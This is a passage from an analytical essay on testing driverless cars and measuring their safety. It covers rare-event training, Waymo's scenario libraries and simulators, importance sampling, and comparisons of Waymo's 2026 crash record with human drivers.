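The car is an improvement as long as m, the rate of new deaths it causes, is less than rh, the rate of deaths it prevents. If h is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles and we assume, roughly, that deaths fall in the same proportion as crashes, the IIHS share of 34% puts the break-even point at 0.40 new deaths per 100 million miles, or one in 250 million. PAVE's 72% puts it at 0.86, or one in about 117 million. New errors could therefore cancel the car's whole safety advantage even if they were so rare that a fleet might drive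 for a year or more before the first death.

The comparison is even stricter against a sober driver. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. That is plausible, since excluding the roughly 19,000 deaths that involve alcohol or speeding leaves about one per 163 million miles. Careful drivers could therefore be worse off in a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver but not safer than they are.

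A last invented example shows how a company could get stuck there. A car causes 0.30 injuries per million miles, of which 0.20 come from a heavy tail of 1,000 kinds of rare machine error, at 0.0002 each. Every special rule that fixes one kind also adds 0.0003 injuries through needless stops and conflicts with other rules, so the engineers can correctly report that each proposed fix would make the car more dangerous. Yet a general ability to notice unfamiliar situations and slow down might prevent half of the 0.20 and add 0.03 in false stops, which would bring the total down to 0.23. The company won't find that design if it judges rare events one at a time, because each is negligible by itself.

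A World Economic Forum (2018) essay raises the question of whether a traffic system designed from scratch for machines would need traffic lights and crosswalks, which exist because human drivers are fallible. In such a system, cars could coordinate at junctions and let people cross anywhere. Removing drunk drivers from today's streets might then be a small improvement to a system built for the wrong kind of driver. But pedestrians and cyclists would still be human, and so would most drivers for decades, so such a system is a long way off. In 2026, driverless cars have to stop for the same traffic lights as everyone else, including lights that are out.

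## Testing rare scenarios in simulation and on closed courses

In the heavy-tail example, engineers fixed each kind of dangerous surprise only after a car had encountered it on the road. They would much rather find these surprises in a simulator or on a closed course, where nobody gets hurt. But rare events are hard to find in any large body of driving, simulated or real, and just as hard to learn from.

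### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, gave this problem its name and a theorem. A neural network learns by many small adjustments. For each batch of examples, the training software works out which way to push each of the network's settings to improve its score, then averages the pushes. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples is informative, for instance because a child nearly ran into the car's path. The other examples push the settings in directions that cancel out on average but still add noise. The theorem compares the variance of the average push with and without that noise:

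Var(all examples) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(informative examples only)

If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the typical error at least a thousand times larger.

In a simplified model, each mile of driving is one example, and one mile in a million is informative. An informative mile pushes a setting one unit in the right direction, and every other mile pushes it one unit up or down at random. After a million miles, the signal is one unit and the noise is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 units. The signal grows in proportion to the mileage and the noise with its square root, so the two become equal after a trillion miles, which Americans take almost four months to drive. If engineers could use only the informative miles, they would reach the same ratio of signal to noise after a million miles, which Waymo's cars cover in California in about three days.

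The factor 1/ρ depends on uninformative examples changing the network's settings as much as informative ones do. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the settings are still close to random. Once a network handles ordinary traffic well, ordinary examples should change it only slightly, so the factor probably overstates the problem later on. The imbalance is still large. Liu and Feng say it is often more than a million to one in safety-critical perception, while the usual methods of rebalancing data can handle less than a thousand to one. It also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer of the events needed to train it.

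Koopman's argument about the heavy tail depends on there being very many kinds of rare event. Liu and Feng consider the shape of the tail not essential, since even one kind of event is hard to learn if it is rare enough and varies in enough ways.

One remedy is to train only on the informative data, but someone has to identify it first. An earlier draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that crash data alone would not be enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Liu and Feng also suggest developing models that generalise better, as people do after less than a hundred hours of driving lessons. They further suggest that cars get into fewer dangerous situations, for example by slowing down beside parked vans.

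### Scenario libraries

Testers can skip uneventful miles by collecting dangerous scenarios. A scenario is a short scripted situation, such as a car pulling out of a driveway at a certain speed when the driverless car is a certain distance away. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the scenario library Waymo used before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

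Engineers first use their expertise to imagine scenarios. They systematically combine types of road user, starting and finishing positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, rule out combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, and add complications such as low sun, a steep hill or a parked vehicle that blocks the view. They compare the result with police crash databases, dashcam footage and studies that film ordinary people driving, to check that no known type of crash is missing. They take realistic speeds and new situations from Waymo's own logs.

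Crash records are of limited use for simulation. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ozone* that a crash report lists separate facts, whereas a simulator needs continuous motion. Their open library links reports to reconstructed paths that fit the road map and the physics of the vehicles. These paths are plausible, but several may fit the same report.

When Waymo moved into San Francisco, it expanded the scenario library it had built for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Its test cars recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final library had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Pedestrians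 or cyclists featured in 48% of them and other vehicles in the rest.

### On the test track

Most of these scenarios began as recordings from a closed course. People in real vehicles acted out the conflict at a safe distance, after rehearsing with only one participant moving at a time. They marked a line on the ground that the others must not cross. Engineers could then edit the recording, for example by moving the other vehicle closer, until the simulated car had to brake or swerve urgently. Mannequins replaced pedestrians where the risk to a person was too high. For high speeds, or for things the track didn't have, such as trams, the engineers built the whole scene in software.

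Recorded sensor data keeps the noise and gaps of real sensors. This matters because Kusano and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how realistic the data were. The simulator also has to reproduce processing delay, because it isn't tied to real time and the driving software could otherwise finish its calculations unrealistically early. Waymo therefore makes each module take as long as it does in its slowest 5% of cases on the road.

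Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software and soft mannequins, and lets the car carry on even if it is going to hit one. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one most of the time. This check is sensible because it makes the simulator err towards pessimism. But it only works with targets that a car can hit harmlessly, so the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles aren't checked this way.

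### The attentive human

Waymo compares its car's performance in each group with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modelled driver is sober and always watching the hazard. Its response time is based on data from attentive people, who respond faster when a danger appears more suddenly. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. No such driver exists, so the model is a demanding standard in these respects.

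To pass, Waymo's car must have no more collisions than the model in each group of scenarios, and no more crashes with a substantial risk of serious injury. It must also do at least as well as the model across all the vehicle scenarios combined, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists, where the model reacts faster. Judging each group separately prevents good results with red-light runners from hiding bad results with children. Kusano and colleagues report that the car met the standard, but they don't report what share of the collisions it or the model avoided.

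In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake with Waymo's car. The car avoided a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts (75%), compared with 10 (62.5%) for a model of an attentive human driver. The car eliminated 93% of the serious-injury risk, and the model eliminated 84%.

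A lead of two in 16 conflicts is weak evidence by itself. The injury figures are more persuasive, since the risk was less than half as high with Waymo's car as with the model, and the car did better wherever the two differed. But they are weak evidence about the present fleet, because the simulated software is probably at least four years old. The results appeared in April 2026, but Kusano and colleagues were already citing the 84% figure in 2022.

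A more basic limit is that the modeled human driver starts at the moment a conflict begins, with the same speed and position as Waymo's car. If the car was going too fast past a school, the modeled driver was too. Koopman raised this objection to Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica.

Waymo's newer model may eventually deal with that. *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance* (2026) presents ReD, short for "reference driver", which Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains the research behind it. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows, so it can miss gentle braking far ahead. It predicts many paths the vehicle might take, and favours lawful ones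 until the vehicle does something unlawful. Surprise builds up as the driver's own plan looks worse. Once surprise passes a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan, and then needs another 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match people's behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it, unchanged, on a car turning out of a side road, and it again came close to what people did. All three conflicts are between vehicles. Waymo says ReD can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, which is the driver Koopman has in mind. Waymo has not yet released results comparing its own cars with that driver.

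### Passing a scenario and meeting it on the road

A library shows whether a car can handle a situation but not how often the situation will occur. Take two invented cars and a library of 100 scenarios:

| | Scenarios failed | How often each failed scenario occurs | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | once in 10,000 miles | 100 |
| Car B | 10 | once in 10 million miles | 1 |

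A car that passes 99% of the tests can still fail a hundred times as often on the road as one that passes 90%, if the scenarios it fails are much more common. Testing against the library measures pᵢ, the chance of failure in each scenario, but not fᵢ, how often that scenario occurs, and the expected-harm formula needs both. Waymo's scenarios are not weighted by frequency, and Kusano and colleagues state clearly that they are not trying to estimate a crash rate. Confusion arises when people quote a pass rate as if it were a crash rate.

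Severity can reverse the ranking again. If car B's failures would kill somebody and car A's would scratch a bumper, car B is the greater safety concern.

### Searching for failures

A scenario library contains situations that somebody thought of or a car recorded. In adversarial search, software looks for failures nobody thought of by changing a simulated scenario until the car crashes.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial driverless lorry in simulation. A car cuts in ahead of the lorry on a motorway, and the simulation adds errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, the lorry had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of them. Those 2,000 runs took 26 hours and only rule out a failure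 rate above about one in 670, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then used two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by trial and error, rewarding it for causing a collision and for using errors that are likely to occur. It produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The second method starts with random errors, keeps the 30% that bring the lorry closest to the car, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats. It produced collisions in nine of 300 runs (3%).

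The generative method found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing but may well be more useful. Its failures were more varied, and its errors were about as likely as those in the random runs. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same pattern repeatedly, and under the researchers' noise model, the errors in a typical run were less likely than the generative method's by a factor with about 600 digits.

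A collision doesn't prove that the planner made a mistake. In four of the nine, the lorry would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which was physically impossible. The other five were planner failures that engineers can work on. The 94.6% figure doesn't represent the chance of a crash on the road, because the adversary was trying to cause one.

### Importance sampling

Testers can make danger common in a simulator and still recover the true crash rate, if they keep track of how much they have exaggerated. Let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash then counts with a weight, the likelihood ratio:

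W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ W(xᵢ) C(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and C is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one mile in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those cases. That makes one crash per million miles. To see 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, a tester would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary miles. Instead, let a sharp cut-in happen on half of all simulated miles. The weight of each crash is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 miles there are 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes, and the estimate is

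100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

or one per million miles, from one five-thousandth of the driving.

The method's estimate from any single test is likely to be badly wrong if the car has another fault that the testers don't know about. Suppose this fault also causes one crash per million miles, but on ordinary stretches with no cut-in. The test contains only 10,000 such miles, so there is a 99% chance that it will miss the fault and the estimate will be half the true crash rate. If the fault does cause a crash in the test, that crash has a weight of about 2 and adds 100 crashes per million miles to the estimate. These errors average out only over many tests.

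In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the risk-management company DNV recommends drawing some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal conditions as a partial safeguard. The example above already splits its tests evenly between the two, and that isn't enough for a fault this rare. DNV also stresses that any resulting guarantee depends on the simulator being realistic and on P being right. P is hard to get right; few people could reliably estimate, for example, how often a crossing guard's stop paddle hangs at her side.

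Long drives are also a problem, because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Over a hundred steps, a ratio of 0.9 at each step gives a weight of about 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 gives almost 14,000. A few runs with huge weights can then determine the whole estimate.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights under control by altering the simulated traffic as little as possible. Nearly all of the traffic behaves normally. At selected moments, the vehicle best placed to cause a crash makes a dangerous move, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

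Training that network runs into the curse of rarity again, because a crash is impossible at most moments of most drives. The researchers deleted those moments and joined the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary experiment where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the time steps made no progress. This is good direct evidence for Liu and Feng's argument.

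The table shows how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
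| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on empty roads among virtual vehicles. The track figures for ordinary traffic were calculated rather than measured by driving the car 25 million times.

The speed-up is impressive, but it applies to a narrow set of dangers because the tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues say the method could include weather and other conditions, given enough data on them. As it stands, it would not reveal that a car mistakes an armchair for road surface or drives into a flood. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event simulators more broadly, saying they often rely on simplified traffic models and so lose realism.

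### A driving test with two parts

A team at the University of Michigan that includes Liu and Feng has since built a test that outsiders could apply to any driverless car without seeing its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate tests for a car's skills and its crash rate. The competency test checks skills one by one, such as avoiding a car that cuts in. The car has a skill only if it avoids a collision in every sampled case, from easy to hard, excluding trivial and physically impossible cases. The other test estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic by importance sampling.

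The rate is meaningful only if the simulated people make mistakes as real people do. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers adjust the chances of different errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

*Part II* (2026) reports that a newer version of Autoware had 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is a platform for research and development, so these results don't indicate how safe Waymo's cars are. But they do show why both measures are useful, since engineers can see from the skills what to repair and a regulator can see from the crash rate that the car should stay off the road.

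Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as evidence against concentrating tests on rare edge cases. The finding supports testing ordinary driving thoroughly, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe, because most driving is ordinary. If 99% of miles were ordinary and produced 90% of the crashes, the remaining 1% would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile. A scraped bumper also counts the same as a death in this figure. And a scene can look usual to a person classifying crashes but be an edge case for the software, as a pedestrian in a bright yellow jacket was for the system that Koopman's team examined.

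### Generated worlds

Since February 2026, Waymo has been able to simulate rare events on demand. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a generative model that produces the camera and lidar data a car would record while driving through an imaginary scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's fleet has never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

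Engineers control the simulation model by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other road users, or typing a description. They can also take a recorded drive and send the car along a different route. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down if the car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded what was there. The model generates the missing parts of the scene. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data.

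Simulation directly addresses the curse of rarity, since engineers can generate a thousand scenes of children chasing balls. The main doubt is whether the simulated sensor data are accurate. A person can tell whether an elephant looks convincing on camera, but hardly anyone knows what one looks like in lidar, and Waymo probably has few real recordings for comparison. Water is a more practical concern, since a still surface can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, so that little or nothing returns. Errors in a simulated flood could make a car wrongly pass or fail a test. Waymo calls its simulations hyper-realistic but published no measurements with the announcement.

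Generating a scene doesn't ensure that the car learns to deal with it, either. Waymo's February examples included a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, yet the incident that led to the flood recall happened two months later. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the car's response to such scenes. Generating a tornado scene also doesn't show how likely it is, so importance sampling can't turn a failure in that scene into a crash rate.

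### What the library leaves out

Waymo has measured the gaps in its library of test scenarios. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions. These were based on moments in road testing when the safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of the collisions, or 25%. Nearly half of those 106 involved an ordinary maneuver, leaving a parking space or driveway, done in a way the engineers hadn't thought of.

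They conclude that the library already covered most scenarios, and that it converges on a representative set as Waymo adds what it finds. The first conclusion is true. Convergence would mean that the share of scenarios missing from the library falls from one review to the next, which a single review can't show. In the mixed world of the heavy-tail example, that share would fall quickly at first and then level off.

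By design, the library also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so it omits those the Waymo car starts. Waymo relies on other methods for the rest, such as hazard analysis and replaying large amounts of recorded driving with new software. None of Waymo's five recent recalls was about reacting too slowly to another driver's mistake, so a car could match the attentive human in all 13,000 scenarios and still need all five recalls.

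### Tuning to the test

Waymo keeps a fixed library of scenarios so that its engineers can compare one software release with the next. They can also use it to test individual changes during development, but choosing among versions by their results on the same scenarios can make the software look better than it is. Suppose a group has 370 scenarios and a company tries 20 versions of its software, each of which would really fail 10% of all such situations. If the versions fail in different places, the best-scoring one will fail only about 7% of this set by chance. The company picks that version and believes it has made progress, although the version would still fail 10% of all such situations.

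The remedy is to withhold some scenarios from the engineers, or to generate new ones for each test, as adversarial search does. The lidar benchmark STU keeps some scans hidden, and Li and colleagues' method scored lower on them. Waymo keeps adding scenarios from the road, which also helps. But new scenarios make it harder to tell whether a better score comes from better software or an easier test, so a company probably needs both withheld scenarios and new ones.

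A simulation score can also make more cautious driving look worse. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that had more simulated collisions than the previous one in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Choosing the release with fewer collisions in these scenarios would have meant returning to the old software, but Waymo's reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it because the car still met the standard.

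## Comparing driverless crash records with human ones

Situations occur on real roads at their true frequency, which no scenario library can guarantee, so a fleet's crash rate directly measures expected harm, including harm from rare events. If removing drunk, distracted and speeding drivers matters most, driverless cars should already hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But human drivers also rarely have serious crashes, so a fleet must drive a great many miles before researchers can detect a difference in their serious-crash rates.

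### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far. If a car causes λ deaths per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a fleet must go so far that a car with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

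e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3/0.0000000109). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. The multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7 after one death and to 6.3 after two, which raises the required distance to 578 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles for a car as safe as the average driver. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

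Injuries are far more common than deaths. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, so most comparisons use injuries. Fleets have also grown. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would drive 275 million in around 16 months. But it collects those miles after release, with passengers aboard, whereas RAND asked what a company could know before release.

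### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

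| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

An earlier Waymo release put the benefit at roughly one serious-injury crash prevented every eight days.

With only three crashes, chance could have made the count somewhat higher or lower. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. That is 1% to 15% of the 58 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The range for injuries of any kind is narrower, 79% to 85%, because the counts are larger.

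Those ranges account only for chance. Waymo relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious, and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the 95% figure to 90%.

### Where the gains are

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
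| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. People crash there when they run a light, misjudge a gap or don't look, so that reduction fits the argument about common human errors. The drop in single-vehicle crashes fits it too, since drunk, sleepy and speeding drivers are prone to running off the road. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh of IIHS said of Waymo's cars, "They have never run off the road into trees."

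Rear-end crashes fell much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, usually with the Waymo in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

The second figure tests the local-maximum argument. If engineers had tuned the car so heavily for rare hazards that it often braked needlessly, drivers behind should hit it more often than they hit cars driven by people. They seem to hit it less often, although the uncertainty ranges from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more. Braking less readily might reduce these crashes further, since the published counts don't show how many of the 88 crashes followed a needless stop. But needless braking has clearly not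 cancelled out the benefits.

### Deaths

The best local comparison for deaths comes from the IIHS data. On surface streets in Waymo's areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice RAND's figure, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

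Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes in that time. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco when a car hit it from behind at high speed. SegmentFault, a website for programmers, describes the crash as a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five. A copy of the federal filing, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as zero.

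The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:20 am on 14 September 2025. Another empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and letting a pedestrian cross when a motorcyclist hit it from behind and fell. According to Boing Boing (2025), a different vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

Neither Waymo vehicle appears to have started the crash it was in. Both crashes still belong in the count, because the figure for human drivers also includes those who did nothing wrong.

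Two fatal crashes against six is a reduction of two thirds, but the range runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. By RAND's method, with two fatal crashes and the local rate of 2.2, Waymo would need to drive about 286 million miles to show that it does better than people, slightly more than it had driven. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, for the same reason. The record to June 2026 therefore suggests fewer deaths but doesn't quite prove it, and the case would be weaker if this count missed a third fatal crash.

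Deaths may also fall less than serious injuries. For human drivers, roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. Waymo's city figures imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of its three were probably the fatal ones. A careful car avoids most ways of killing somebody, but it can do little about a speeding driver who hits it at a red light. (With only three crashes, this may of course be chance.)

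Similar crashes have happened since June. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August death in Dallas, which is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding vehicle hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection. Three people went to hospital, and the speeding driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

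### Building the human benchmark

The result depends as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Americans as a whole suffer 0.74 injuries per million miles, which makes Waymo look only 9% better than average. The table shows how that gap grows to 82%. The steps are approximate because the middle rows apply Waymo's mix of cities to the IIHS figures and the sources cover somewhat different years.

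| Human benchmark | Rate per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt, all American roads | 0.74 | 9% lower |
| Vehicles in injury crashes, surface streets in four of Waymo's areas | 1.42 | 53% lower |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 2.09 | 68% lower |
| Waymo's benchmark, weighted towards the streets its cars use | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first step counts vehicles in crashes instead of people hurt. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts every crash one of its cars is in, so the human figure has to count both cars. This step also excludes freeways and country roads. ifeng's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Electrek, objects that human drivers look worse without their relatively safe freeway miles.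 But Waymo's cars weren't making driverless trips on freeways in the years IIHS studied, so including those miles would have unfairly favored the human drivers. None of these figures therefore supports a claim about freeways, where California has since banned Waymo.

The second step corrects for human drivers' unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human crash rate from police reports by 0.68. Driverless car companies must report every injury, and the cars' cameras record the collision. The true correction may differ between cities, but leaving it out of Waymo's own benchmark would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use this correction.

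In the last step, which matters most, Waymo weights human crashes towards the neighbourhoods its cars serve, since people crash more in dense districts. Its San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS rate for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, would be about 1.9 after the correction for unreported crashes. Yet Waymo's cars have similar rates in San Francisco (0.67), Phoenix (0.56) and Los Angeles (0.86). Either the cars cope unusually well with dense streets or the weighting exaggerates how dangerous those streets are for people.

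Weighting by place is right in principle, and outsiders can check it because Waymo publishes the data by small map area. Without the weighting, the reduction would still be about two thirds.

### The driver, the vehicle and the empty seat

The average human driver is a low standard. A headline in Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low". Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

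Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes holds up under a rough test that is rather unfavourable to the company. Alcohol and speeding are involved in just under half of American road deaths. If the same is true of serious-injury crashes, removing half of the 58 expected, while still counting the drunk drivers' miles, leaves 29. Waymo had three, which is 90% fewer. Without the weighting by neighbourhood, the 29 falls to about 16. Three is still 81% fewer than that, although the range widens to between 45% and 96%.

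Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance systems, but vehicle age explains very little of the difference in insurance claims. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than human drivers in vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

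Empty seats explain more of the difference in injury crashes. Of the 64 Waymo cars whose crashes Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones, 31 had nobody inside. A known or possible injury occurred in 19% of the crashes with empty cars, compared with 45% of those with people aboard. If both groups had the higher rate, Waymo's injury crash total would have been nearly 40% higher, and its reduction would have been about 75% instead of 82%. Waymo points out that its airbag figure, which doesn't depend on passengers, also shows an 82% reduction.

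Empty seats reduce injuries because nobody can be hurt in them, but driving to collect passengers adds miles. If every mile with a passenger required another without one, Waymo would cause 64% fewer injury crashes per mile with a passenger, not 82%. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service increased crashes, but that threshold is too low. If its cars replaced all others and kept an 82% lower crash rate, traffic would have to grow to more than five times its current level.

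### Changing software and company figures

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists several reasons to distrust safety arguments based on miles driven. A software update or a change in the streets can invalidate earlier experience. Human crash rates vary widely, so a company can choose a flattering one for comparison. A company can also count only the crashes for which its car was mostly to blame.

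Waymo's main comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, but it pools all software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Comparing successive data releases partly checks whether newer software is less safe. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over the miles to March, and the figure was still 82% in June. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative figure would have fallen to about 79%. Recent updates have therefore probably not made the car dramatically worse, but this check could easily miss a smaller decline in safety or one confined to a particular situation.

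Waymo's employees produced most of this evidence. Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation and says critics object that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance and that the data include few severe crashes. Waymo's method has been peer reviewed, and anyone can download the data behind it. The law requires the company to report crashes but not mileage, which it discloses voluntarily. An 82% reduction in crash rate would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

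### What outsiders found

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues instead started with 977 incidents reported across all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because no real crash occurred, a human was driving or the car was not on a public road. For the other 736, they considered whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

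Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (range 60% to 75%). That is about twice the one-third reduction IIHS predicted in 2020, although IIHS assumed that every vehicle in the country would be self-driving.

The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 gives more than seven crashes per million miles, which is higher than the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. Counting only the 25 that were clearly serious enough to compare with police-reported crashes gives 0.5, which is 88% lower than the human rate. The first comparison makes little sense, since in 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. IIHS also counted 39 doubtful cases, so its figure of 68% lower is a more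 cautious estimate.

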